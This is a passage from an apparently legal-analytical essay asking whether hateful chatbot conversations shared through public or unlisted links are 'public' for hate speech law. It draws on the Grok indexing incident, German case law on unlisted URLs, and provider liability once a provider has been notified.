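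Grok's users had no such choice. When someone pressed "share", xAI created a unique link and made it available to search engines without warning. Martin (2025) found in *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations. He described some as bigoted, and others gave instructions for making drugs and a bomb. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had shared a summary of his blog posts with his team and was shocked to learn that it was on Google. Users of X had been warning about the problem since January.

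Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, adds that many users of Meta's AI app did not realise that its share feature published their chats to a feed inside the app. A hateful passage in that feed would be public even if no search engine found it.

Nobody appears to have faced a hate speech charge over any of these conversations, but they show that a user and a provider can have different intentions. Suppose the user in the test exchange had shared the passage through ChatGPT and ticked the box. If she understood the note, she did much the same as in Variant D. If she ticked the box out of habit, a Canadian court could treat the disclosure as the kind of accident *Keegstra* excuses, though the note would make that explanation less believable.

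With Grok, the user could have thought she was in Variant C, sending one friend a link, while xAI put the page where anyone could find it. She would have a good argument that she never intended to publish. xAI would have more difficulty defending itself. Pointing out that search engines did the indexing would not help it much because, as Google told Martin, the publishers of web pages "have full control over whether they are indexed". xAI had made the conversations available to the public in the ordinary sense of the words, and the user, who didn't know this, made no free choice that came between xAI's decision and the result.

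That would establish publicity, but the prosecutor would still have to prove what people at the company knew about the content. Deciding to make 370,000 unread conversations searchable is careless about privacy, and it must have been obvious that some would be unpleasant. Under German law, it is debatable whether this amounts to accepting that hateful propaganda would be among them. In Norway, where gross negligence is enough, the months of warnings on X would help the prosecutor.

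### Whether an unlisted link is public

Most shared links do not appear in search results. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* now says that shared pages are not intended for indexing, but that anyone with a link created from a personal account can open and forward it. Users cannot limit such a link to named people. The question is whether the text becomes available to the public once the link exists, or only when the link circulates.

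A German copyright case supports the second answer. A seller used a photograph of a loudspeaker on an online marketplace without permission. After he promised to stop, the photograph no longer appeared in the advertisement, but anyone who typed in its address of about 70 characters could still open it. According to the summary in *Speaker Photo [Lautsprecherfoto]* (2022), the Federal Court of Justice held that this did not make the photograph available to the public. Experience suggested that only people who had saved the address earlier, or got it from someone who had, would enter it, and the court did not consider them a fairly large number of people.

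The law firm DLA Piper thinks the reasoning may apply beyond copyright, particularly to press and speech disputes (DLA Piper's *BGH*). The reasoning fits hate speech law reasonably well. If the user sends an unguessable link to one friend, strangers could in theory open the page but have no realistic way to find it, so the link works much like a password given to one person. This also agrees with the Council of Europe's test of a predetermined receiver.

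However, people create chatbot links to share them, whereas the old address of the loudspeaker photograph was a leftover that no one was likely to use. If the user posts the link on an open forum, the passage is public even though it sits on the provider's page and the forum shows only a string of characters. If she sends it to a group, a court should look at the group, just as if she had pasted in the text. A link that opens only for members of a company's workspace would raise the same question about closed groups, and if the company has thousands of employees, the members might well not count as a private circle.

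Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats* tells users to "treat a public link as public", even if they have sent it to only one person. This is sensible privacy advice, because the recipient can forward the link and the user can't prevent it. But it should not decide a criminal case, because a letter isn't public just because someone could photocopy it.

In July 2026, Reddit users found that a particular search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude conversations on Google, according to Nolan (2026) in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*. Anthropic said that it did not give search engines directories of shared chats and that nobody could guess the links. It also said that a person who shares a conversation is making it "publicly accessible". A prosecutor could quote that against a user, but it describes how the feature works, not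 what the user understood when sharing. Anthropic's help page says that every shared chat page carries an instruction asking search engines not to list it. This step puts a company in a much better position than xAI was, because any exposure happens despite the company's efforts.

A user who deletes the link to a shared chatbot conversation stops people from opening the original page but does not remove copies that others have saved. A researcher found more than 130,000 chatbot conversations on the Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, according to 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats*. A court should not treat the user as continuing to publish copies she cannot delete.

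It is different if she or the provider learns that a hateful conversation is open to everyone and leaves it up. Copyright courts have dealt with such delays by companies that host files for their users. In Bundesgerichtshof (2022), a case before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, a host received an email asking it to block a link to ten music recordings. The host confirmed receipt, but the file was still available afterwards. The EU Court of Justice had held in 2021 that a host can itself communicate a work to the public if it knows of a particular unlawful file and does not promptly remove it. A criminal court would also need proof of the mental element. But a provider that has received a link to the passage, read it and kept the page online can no longer say that it did not know what its chatbot wrote.
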